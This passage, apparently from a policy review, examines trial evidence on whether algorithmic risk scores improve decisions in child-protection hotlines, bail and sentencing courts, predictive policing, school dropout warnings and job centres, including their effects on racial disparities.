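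The teams' notes hint at how a score based on old records could help them judge a new allegation. When teams could see the score, they were more likely to mention siblings or custody (63 percent of cases instead of 59) and to use words such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (69 percent instead of 65). Nearly all the benefit came in hard cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted 15 minutes or more. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up a long file, which freed the team to ask what had changed in the family since. They cannot rule out that any number, whatever its value, would have reminded teams to think about family history. If so, a much simpler prompt might work as well.

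Following the score mechanically would probably have been no better than letting workers use it as a tool. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that favoured the rule. Assuming plausible effects of an investigation, workers with the tool still did slightly better, though the gap could be due to chance. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did on their own.

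They also found little case for Allegheny's policy of investigating high scorers by default. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, but only about 0.1 above when they had it. A default would therefore have caught few more endangered children.

### Northampton and Douglas counties

Staff in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, responded to the score more as expected. For 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months, Baron and colleagues randomised whether supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, saw a score next to the usual case records. Among the children at highest predicted risk, access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that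 the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

The third trial took place in Douglas County, Colorado, where the agency ran a year-long lottery from February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. As noted earlier, this trial was too weak to detect effects on later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the lottery was drawn by team and day instead of by family, so a family reported twice could fall into both groups. The transcripts that Wildeman and three co-authors analyzed come from this county. They cover 207 reports, and teams could see a score for only some of them. The researchers identified just two decisions that workers changed because a score was high. Workers who disagreed with a score said that it relied too heavily on old records and lacked context.

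The score may have helped more than two changed decisions suggest. In the larger Colorado trial, too, teams seldom moved towards the score, yet their choices still seem to have improved. A transcript shows when somebody changes a decision aloud, but it may not show that a score prompted a better question.

### Do fewer reports mean less harm?

Northampton's later referrals count the problems that people noticed and chose to report, so a fall in referrals may not mean that fewer children suffered abuse or neglect. Moving a child to foster care can lower the count by itself. Suppose the score leads to 20 extra removals per 1,000 children, and each of those children would otherwise have had one more report at home. Referrals could then fall by 20 per 1,000 with no change for anyone else. Some of the 20 children would be safer, but others may have been taken from their parents for no good reason,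 and referrals would fall in both cases.

The number of referrals can also understate a score's benefit, because families who receive services meet more professionals, many of whom must by law report their suspicions. If the score brought high-risk children into contact with more of these professionals and referrals still fell, the benefit was larger than the fall suggests.

Other evidence suggests treating referrals cautiously. Grimon and Mills found fewer worrying hospital visits, but repeat referrals fell by only 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Repeat reports from the police, which investigations tend to confirm, fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Allegheny County's tool originally predicted repeat referrals as well as removals. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk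 Models in Child Welfare* (2024), later versions dropped referrals because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

The Northampton trial is therefore moderate evidence that the score reduced harm and good evidence that it changed what the county did. The reduction came with more foster care, so its value depends partly on whether those placements did the children good. The gain in Colorado came without any detectable increase in state action, but a county that buys similar software can't assume it will get the same result. If the county's tool predicts removal, as Allegheny's does, checking the predictions against its own removals can be misleading, because a score that leads staff to remove more high-scoring children will look accurate as a result.

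### Allegheny before and after

Allegheny County has used its tool for longer than any of these counties, but it gave the tool to every worker at once, so evaluators have had to compare the periods before and after the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 34,000 children reported after the launch with about 31,000 reported before it. Decisions to investigate became more accurate by the measure described earlier, but the improvement partly faded over time, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, and the 11 busiest screeners did not become more consistent with one another.

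This measure counts an investigation as justified if somebody reports the family again within 60 days. By then the child may have suffered more harm, so improvement on the measure does not show that the investigations helped.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared Allegheny County's handling of referrals involving Black and White children from 2010 to 2020. Before the county adopted the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The gap was 6 points between referrals with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards. The tool narrowed the overall investigation gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals from home within three months roughly in half, by about 1.7 points. Both changes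 were concentrated among high-scoring families, whom the county investigates by default.

The removal result held up when the researchers used abuse allegations, all of which the county must investigate regardless of score, as a comparison group. The design measures how Black and White families' chances changed relative to each other, so it cannot by itself show whether fewer Black children went through investigations.

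NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless removals, had already objected that the county was closing its racial gap by drawing in more white children rather than fewer children of colour. The objection has force because a gap between 50 and 40 percent shrinks if the lower figure rises to 45, even though no Black family is better off. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results give it some support, since the tool halted a decline in investigations, most strongly for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that error rates fell for both races after the launch. The county investigated fewer families whose children it did not go on to remove, and it missed fewer whose children it later removed. But this evidence again uses removal, which the county itself influences, as the test of who was in danger.

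### Larger studies, smaller effects

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses an accidental comparison that was close to random assignment. Because of a limitation in the case-management software, teams in a large county in the western United States could see the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study compared how decisions changed in the two sets of meetings, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Morning teams sent investigators to fewer low-risk families and put more of the cases they accepted on a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk families did not change. The effects were small and faded after the first few months.

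The effect also faded in Allegheny, which bears on how far to trust a 17-month trial. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial. It disappeared for those who entered in the last quarter, perhaps only because they had little time left to visit a hospital. Grimon and Mills cannot say what happened after the trial ended and every team got the score.

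The widest study, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024), is less encouraging. It matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted predictive tools. Agencies use these tools at a later stage than the hotline. The most common one flags any child with a predicted risk above 50 percent, and a supervisor then reviews the file before the agency decides whether maltreatment took place. After counties adopted the tools, agencies confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often overall. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children and among children at low risk, but rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce the chance that an agency would confirm maltreatment of the same child again.

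Eiermann concludes that such tools can reduce state intervention in the lives of minorities while increasing it in the lives of poor families. The null result on repeat maltreatment is harder to interpret, because closer reviews can raise the number of confirmed cases even if fewer children are harmed. The study therefore doesn't contradict the Colorado trial, which used hospital records and a tool at the hotline. But it shows that counties using predictive tools can change whom they intervene with and see no gain in safety.

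### Were the designers too close?

Vaithianathan, who led the design of the Colorado tool, co-wrote both the recent Allegheny study and the morning-and-afternoon study. Emily Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote the Allegheny study, and she and Vaithianathan lead a research programme on risk modelling. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but their trial is part of that programme, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics supplied both the scores and the record of who got them.

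People who have spent years on a tool may unintentionally interpret ambiguous results in its favor. The main safeguard in Colorado is that data on the key outcomes came from the state's hospital association and that the researchers listed those outcomes publicly in advance. Allegheny County also used an outside evaluator. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), it awarded the impact evaluation to Stanford University, and foundations helped pay for the work. Haim and Vaithianathan reported small and fading effects, which suggests they were not simply promoting the tool.

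Still, Eiermann and the Douglas County team, who had no part in building the tools, report some of the least impressive results. They also studied a different stage of the process and a weaker trial, so that may have nothing to do with their independence. Having an outside team repeat the Colorado trial, with hospital records and a harm index fixed in advance, would be more informative than further argument about motives.

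### What families bear

About 37 percent of American children go through a child-protection investigation before adulthood, and a visit can be traumatic even when the investigator finds nothing. The harm index leaves out this trauma and the grief of a family that loses a child to foster care by mistake.

The case for the tool is fairly good in Colorado. The number of investigations did not rise, so if teams investigated more endangered children, some blameless families were not investigated. The clearest sign of this is that, among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. The size of this change is very uncertain because only 170 Black children took part and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Haim and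 Vaithianathan's results point the same way for low-risk families in general.

The defence is weaker in Northampton, where the score led to more removals, and in places where a high score triggers an investigation by default. In both cases, evaluators ought to count the full burden on families before they call the result a benefit.

### Would it work elsewhere?

The Colorado county is about 92 percent white, and its median household income is about 15 percent above the national figure. Its teams decide together, as state law requires. In Allegheny County, more than half of referrals involve a Black child, and a screener makes a recommendation that a supervisor approves. Grimon and Mills argue that their findings should apply in places where workers make informed but noisy judgements and large mistakes have serious consequences. Most hotlines fit that description. They also think the tool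 worked partly because staff knew exactly what it left out. A county that adds the new allegation to the model, hoping for a more accurate score, could lose that advantage. Eiermann's finding that effects differed from county to county is another reason to test locally.

Some agencies may not get as far as a trial. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre in England, built models from the records of four local councils. None reached the accuracy the researchers had set in advance, and on average the models missed four out of five children at risk. No social worker acted on the predictions, so the study could not have shown a benefit. One likely reason for the poor results is a shortage of data, since a single council sees far fewer children than the Colorado model was trained on. Councils that want to try again would probably have to pool their records first.

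## Do risk scores and crime predictions help courts and police?

Most of the evidence on courts concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the person may go home until trial and whether to require a cash deposit first. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of an experiment in Wisconsin, describes a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risk of releasing them is high enough. Judges therefore have to predict who will miss court dates or commit a new crime, a task that seems well suited to a predictive tool.

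### The forecast from New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the most influential case for such a tool in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They built a model from New York City arrest records and used it to replay past bail decisions, relying on the comparison of lenient and strict judges described earlier. They estimated that releasing people in the order the model ranked them could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missed court dates, because New York told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not appear.

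The judges appeared to make large mistakes. They released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. But the forecast, like other simulations based on past records, assumes that judges always follow the ranking.

### Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. She told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

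Even the first gain was smaller than it looks, since some of the people spared bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of defendants released before trial, and both missed court dates and new crimes rose. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) estimates that if judges had followed the recommendations in every case, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points.

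Judges outside Kentucky have also departed from pretrial recommendations. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article, a federal judge found that bail judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

Kentucky's judges responded, at least for a while, to advice against requiring money bail. They were already receiving risk predictions before June 2011, but that month cases below a cut-off also began to come with this advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change. It finds that the advice raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent, although the predictions were the same as before.

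Albright's explanation is that official advice gives judges political cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can expect blame, but can share it with the legislature if the release followed that advice. If this is right, some of the apparent effect of prediction comes from the instruction to judges, and the legislature could have issued a similar instruction using a much simpler rule, such as one based on the charge.

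The advice also helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Checking the formula for racial bias would not have found this, since the formula treated the two groups alike.

### Virginia

Virginia's judges see risk scores when they sentence people for some felonies, so a high score can mean more time in prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version, they reported that judges' use of the scores led to longer sentences for high-scoring people and shorter ones for low-scoring people, but they found no robust evidence that this change reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

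The judges deviated systematically from the recommendations. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the formula gives them higher scores, but judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A researcher who evaluates these decisions only by reoffending will count each lenient decision as an error.

This also matters for the New York forecast. Part of the gap between the model and the judges could come from judges' poor predictions, which a score might correct. Another part could come from judges pursuing aims that the model leaves out, which a score will not change. Testing the model on old records cannot easily separate the two.

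### The Dane County trial

Kentucky and Virginia gave their scores to all judges at once, so researchers had to rely on comparisons over time or around a cut-off. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the lottery mentioned earlier from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with help from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab. The lottery tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The assessment scores the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and has a separate warning flag for violent crime. Local rules then turn the scores and flag into a recommendation.

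In half of the hearings, the official who set bail received a printout with the scores and the recommendation. In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published an analysis of 1,891 first arrests, using the method explained earlier for estimating changes in errors when some outcomes are hidden.

The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Receiving the printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points. It did not change the judge's overall error rate, the rate of wrongful releases, or the rate of needless bail demands.

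Following the formula automatically would probably have been worse than relying on the judge's decisions. The formula was harsher and would have demanded bail from many more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. The judge was clearly better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the data could not show which was better, but the formula was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

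The researchers also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model made by Meta, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge, and it demanded bail needlessly more often in every group they examined. Llama 3 is now old, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model would do with a fuller case file.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout was worth having only for defendants who had both fairly high scores on the two scales and the violence flag. Showing it in those cases alone would have prevented about one error in every 100 cases.

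These results come from one judge and about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the researchers describe them as an illustration of their method. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the rest and reports modest changes in decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, release without a deposit fell from 58 to 45 percent when the printout was available. But 28 percent of people with the printout had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27 percent without it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

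Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is a little stronger than a trial can show. If 1,891 first arrests were 40 percent of the total, the trial had about 4,700 cases. With that many, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in new arrests to a rise of about 3.6, so a small benefit is still possible. The trial nearly rules out a fall of a quarter in Dane County, like the one forecast for New York, which would have been nearly 7 points.

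One change may have been for the better. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, found that the types and amounts of bail in the first year's data varied much less when the printout was available. People who think similar defendants should get similar treatment may value this for its own sake, provided the common standard is a good one.

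### Why nothing changed

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call guesses. One is that the scores predicted badly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The tool has predicted better elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes summaries of studies of the assessment, lists one from Fulton County, Georgia, in which people with higher scores were significantly more likely to miss court or be arrested again. The Dane County comparison may also understate the scores' accuracy, because it leaves out people who spent the whole period in jail, and the high scorers whom officials released may have had something in their favour that the formula ignores.

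The other explanation is that bail decisions have little effect on what people do. The researchers estimated that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the decision. Combined with the 5.6-point change in agreement, this gives a rough upper limit on the tool's effect. In 1,000 hearings, the tool would change about 56 decisions, and about 3 of those would change what the person did, so even a perfect score's effect would have been very hard to detect in the results.

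If this is right, the county could demand bail less often with little loss, and it would not need a score to do that. The score could help only if it identified the 5 percent, which it wasn't designed to do.

### Four counties in Utah

The same research group has since run a larger trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. The trial randomly assigned people rather than cases, so anyone arrested twice stayed in the same group. At this stage judges decided without a hearing, working at a computer from the charges, the arresting officer's short sworn statement and any criminal records they chose to look up. They also saw the assessment for people in one group but not the other.

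In Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, but in Utah they were more lenient. In cases where the assessment favoured release, Utah judges demanded bail about four fifths of the time without it and about seven tenths of the time with it. The same formula, with different local rules, thus made bail more likely in one court and less likely in the others, which is a reason to doubt that the tool generally makes courts tougher or more lenient.

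The published counts are enough to apply the arithmetic from the Dane County method:

| Per 1,000 cases in Utah | Without the assessment | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 183 | 236 | +53 |
| Released and rearrested within two years | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| Released and not rearrested | 161 | 206 | +45 |

By this count, the assessment led to about 8 more wrongful releases and 45 fewer needless demands for bail per 1,000 cases. That is an improvement if a needless demand is at least a fifth as bad as a wrongful release. Many people would agree that it is, since somebody who cannot pay may spend weeks in jail, but a victim of someone wrongly released might disagree. Across all cases, including those with bail, about 16 percent of people were rearrested without the assessment and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

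Imai and colleagues argue that this way of counting errors is too crude, because it treats a release as wrongful whenever police rearrest the person, even if bail would have made no difference. They sort defendants into four types by what would happen under each decision. *Safe* people are not rearrested either way, and *hopeless* people are rearrested either way. *Preventable* people are rearrested only without bail, and *backlash* people only with it, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. An ordinary risk score targets by risk rather than by the effect of bail, so it gives the same number to a preventable defendant and a hopeless one, although bail prevents rearrest only for the first.

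Nobody can see which type a person is, so the researchers estimated the average results of different policies instead. They varied how heavily they counted the harm of demanding bail, the harm of a crime that happens despite bail, and regret over a decision that turned out to be unnecessary. The more harmful they assumed bail to be, the more clearly judges with the assessment did better than judges without it. For some combinations of values judges did better alone, and for others the results were inconclusive. The researchers also used a simple two-step rule to choose a policy for each set of values, and these policies often differed from current practice in how much bail they called for.

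Unlike the plain comparison between the two groups, these further estimates assume that nothing outside the files influenced both the judges' decisions and what defendants did later. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the material the judges saw, including the officers' statements. The trial also left out people whose out-of-state criminal records Utah's software could not read.

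### Reforms that came in a bundle

Supporters of risk assessment often point to places that adopted risk scores and then jailed fewer people without an increase in crime. MDRC, an American organisation that evaluates social programmes, studied two such places in its 2019 series *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*.

New Jersey began using a pretrial risk assessment in January 2017 under a law that also nearly ended cash bail, let judges detain people they considered dangerous without bail, created a supervision service and set deadlines for trials. MDRC found that people then spent less time in jail than earlier trends predicted. Part of the drop happened before any judge saw a score, because police made fewer arrests for minor offences. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also released more people without a rise in missed court dates or new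 charges, but much of the change came from a first decision that officials made before anyone calculated the score.

These are good results for the reforms. To credit the score, an evaluator would need to compare these courts with similar ones that made all the other changes without it, and there were none. *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), a more recent Center for Justice Innovation report on New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, has the same limitation. It covers reforms ranging from treatment in place of jail to a risk assessment tool for judges, and the tool could have contributed a great deal or nothing. Dane County's lottery gives some reason to suspect that the contribution was closer to nothing, because the score was the only difference between the groups there.

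### Predicting where crime will happen

Police have used predictions to decide where to patrol and whom to watch. Many experiments have found that patrolling known trouble spots reduces crime, so software that forecasts those spots needs to do better than a map of last month's crimes drawn by an analyst who knows the city.

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran an early test of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. For seven months, three police districts chosen by lottery received forecasts of property crime, and three others used ordinary maps of recent crimes. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups. The trial could have missed a real effect because it included only six districts and commanders varied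 in how far they carried out the plan.

The best-known favourable result comes from a trial in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. Random assignment determined each day whether officers patrolled small areas picked by an algorithm or by the force's own analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) report that the algorithm's areas captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. They also estimate that patrols using the algorithm's forecasts cut crime by 7.4 percent on average, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

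The first of these findings is strong evidence of accuracy. The second is weaker than a randomised result would normally be, because it depends on how many minutes officers spent in the marked areas, which was not randomised. On busy days there is more crime and officers have less time to patrol, so patrols will seem to prevent crime even if they have no effect. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm. Kent stopped using PredPol in 2018 and Los Angeles in 2020.

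The Philadelphia experiment had no such tie to a vendor and was better suited to testing what officers should do with a forecast. *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how Temple University researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first group, officers were told where the software expected crime. The second group sent marked cars there, the third sent unmarked cars, and the fourth carried on as usual. Property crime in the predicted areas was 31 percent lower than expected with marked cars, but the difference was not statistically significant because the areas were so small and had so few crimes. Neither of the other approaches produced a meaningful reduction. The researchers thought that even the gain from marked cars was probably too small to affect crime across a whole district.

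The forecast alone had no effect, but a police car parked in view may have had one. The experiment cannot show whether the car would have been as effective in a place chosen by an analyst, because no group tested that.

In 2023, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 by PredPol's software, which has since been renamed Geolitica. Fewer than 100, or less than half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type later reported in the predicted place and shift. A police captain said officers seldom used the predictions.

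Even a hit rate this low needs a baseline, because burglaries are rare and any forecast for one small area on one shift will nearly always be wrong. If areas drawn at random had matched a crime 0.1 percent of the time, the software would have been four times as good as chance, but an officer would still have had to visit more than 200 places to be near one crime. The Markup's figure shows that patrols could gain little from the software, however much better than chance it was.

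All of this software dates from 2018 or earlier, and newer models may forecast crime better. But in Shreveport and Philadelphia, finding something useful for officers to do with a forecast was at least as big a problem as the quality of the forecasts, and a better model does not solve that.

### Predicting who will be shot

In 2013, Chicago's police drew up a list of 426 residents whom a model rated as most likely to be involved in a shooting, based largely on whom they had been arrested with. *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, the RAND researchers who had worked in Shreveport, compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects. Commanders had received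 little guidance on how to protect the people on it. The police dropped the list in 2019.

A later Chicago programme combined prediction with help, offering men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and therapy. It found them through an algorithm, street outreach workers, and referrals from jails and prisons. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men. The predictions were good. For every 100 men in the group without the programme, there were 11 cases of a man being shot or killed within 20 months. The programme did not significantly change the main measure of serious violence. But among the men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent, and the number of men shot or killed fell by 43 percent. These gains were largest among the referred men whom the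 algorithm also rated as high-risk.

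## Do predictions help schools, job centres and welfare offices?

Schools and job centres can usually offer help such as tutoring, advice or a training course to the people a predictive tool identifies. Welfare offices mostly use predictions to decide whose claims to check, so the burden falls on the people identified and most of the benefit goes to public funds.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

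By 2015 more than half of American public schools had an early-warning system for spotting pupils who might drop out. Wisconsin's system, launched in 2012, estimates the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, will finish high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list twice a year with a green, yellow or red mark beside each name. The state recommends but does not require that schools attend first to the pupils marked red. Counsellors mainly use the marks to sort new pupils as they enter high school.

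*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils to graduation. The prediction system ranked them well by their likelihood of graduating on time, with an area under the curve of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of pupils marked green graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those marked yellow and fewer than 70 percent of those marked red.

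The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, and did so more for some groups than others. Among pupils whose real chance was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 35 percent and non-White pupils around 60 percent. Underestimating all pupils equally would do little harm if schools used only the ranking, but this difference affects the ranking too. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach a White pupil before a non-White pupil in equal need.

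To find out whether the marks helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below a threshold. Pupils who score below about 75.5 percent get a red mark. Among roughly 1,900 pupils close to that line, those marked red were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those marked yellow (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Near the threshold between yellow and green, pupils marked yellow were an estimated 2.2 points more likely to graduate on time than those marked green (−2.7 to 7.1).

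A gain of five points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain at all. The comparison covered only districts that looked at the scores at least once a year, so unused scores do not fully explain the lack of a clear gain. The researchers suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to give effective help to students marked in red.

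Even a clear gap in outcomes at the threshold could overstate the benefit, because counsellors who give more time to pupils marked red may have less for those marked yellow.

### Could schools do without individual scores?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They built one model from all the available data and another from only school and district data, such as size, spending and average test results. Each model picked the 11 percent of pupils it rated least likely to graduate, the same share that the state marks red. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those picked by the school-level model.

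The full model found pupils at somewhat higher risk. The researchers argue that this makes no practical difference. If the help on offer raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, both groups benefit equally. With about 65,000 pupils in each grade, either list would contain about 7,000 names, and helping those pupils would lead to roughly 360 extra graduates.

This argument depends on the researchers' assumption that the help works equally well in both groups, which they could not test directly. The help could work better in either group. Pupils on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help, as the New York students nearest to applying for aid were. But a school-level list gives every pupil in the same school and district the same score, so it misses struggling pupils in successful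 schools. About 10 percent of the pupils in the test were missed in this way, although the full model put their chance of graduating below 90 percent.

Targeting schools rather than single pupils also makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this kind of prediction "provides a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of the state's dropouts, and a state official could probably find them without machine learning. The result holds in Wisconsin because rich and poor pupils there mostly attend different schools, and the researchers warn against applying it to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

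### Trials in schools and colleges

Wisconsin gave its scores to every district, but other early-warning systems have been tested in randomised trials. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 pupils. About half of the schools, chosen by lottery, adopted an early-warning system. The trial's report found that after a year, fewer pupils in those schools than in the others were chronically absent or had failed a course. It found no change in suspensions or in the share of pupils with low average grades, and the schools had considerable trouble putting the system into practice. A second trial, covering 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions.

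Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more pupils graduated. Better attendance probably helps, but a school can also improve it without predictions by checking the register and phoning parents whenever a child is absent.

The best result comes from a university. Liu and colleagues report that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. The gain is large and statistically significant, graduation is the outcome that matters, and the long follow-up makes the result more convincing than those of the school trials. But the students received a package of advice and data, so the trial does not show how much of the gain the university would have kept if advisers had used a simpler rule, such as contacting everyone who had failed a course.

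### Advice that caseworkers ignored

In the Swiss pilot mentioned earlier, the economists Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner tested targeting by effect, a more ambitious approach than risk scoring. Their system estimated how each unemployed person would fare after each available programme, such as a language course or a temporary job, and recommended the one with the best forecast. In the pilot offices, a lottery gave the system to half of the caseworkers, who could still choose any programme.

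The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the recommended programmes would have got people into work sooner. It does show that giving these staff the system on these terms had little benefit. Behncke and colleagues, who reported the experiment in 2009, concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow such advice. But the system's estimates came from past records and could be wrong, so an office that pushed staff to comply would need a second trial to check that compliance helped jobseekers.

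Kentucky gave its staff much less choice. Since the 1990s, American states have had to predict which unemployment claimants are likely to use up their benefits and require some of them to attend job-search services. Kentucky sorted claimants into score groups, and each office filled its places from the highest group down. When an office had too few places for everyone in the last group it reached, a lottery decided who had to attend.

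In 2003 the economist Dan Black and colleagues reported that people who had to attend drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks than people with the same score who did not have to, and later earned over $1,000 more. Much of the difference came from claimants who stopped claiming early, often before they had received any service. Some may have already found work, or been able to find it quickly once claiming became less convenient.

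This is a real gain, but the lottery compared people with the same score, so it measured the effect of the requirement, not of the prediction. Using the score to choose claimants would be justified only if those with higher scores gained more, and the researchers found little sign that they did. An office that chose claimants at random might have done about as well.

A much larger French trial tested advice given directly to jobseekers. The French employment service and a team of economists randomly invited some of about 212,000 jobseekers to use a website that drew on their personal data to suggest search methods, occupations and places to look. Users followed some of the suggestions, but the researchers found no effect on employment over the next 18 months. The trial did not involve officials making decisions about jobseekers, so it is only indirect evidence about job centres, but it shows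 that personalised advice may add little when nothing else changes.

Most other European research has examined whether profiling treats groups fairly. Austria's employment service, for example, developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three tiers using information including gender and caring duties. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of systems in use are rare. The audit uses five years of real decisions to look for disparities between groups. Passing such an audit would not show that an agency helps people find work.

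Some tools are abandoned before anyone evaluates them. Booth (2025) reported in *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* that British ministers had dropped or shut down at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to improve job centres. Officials had admitted internally that it was hard to make such systems "scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested".

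### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and the investigation can delay payments. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began building Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

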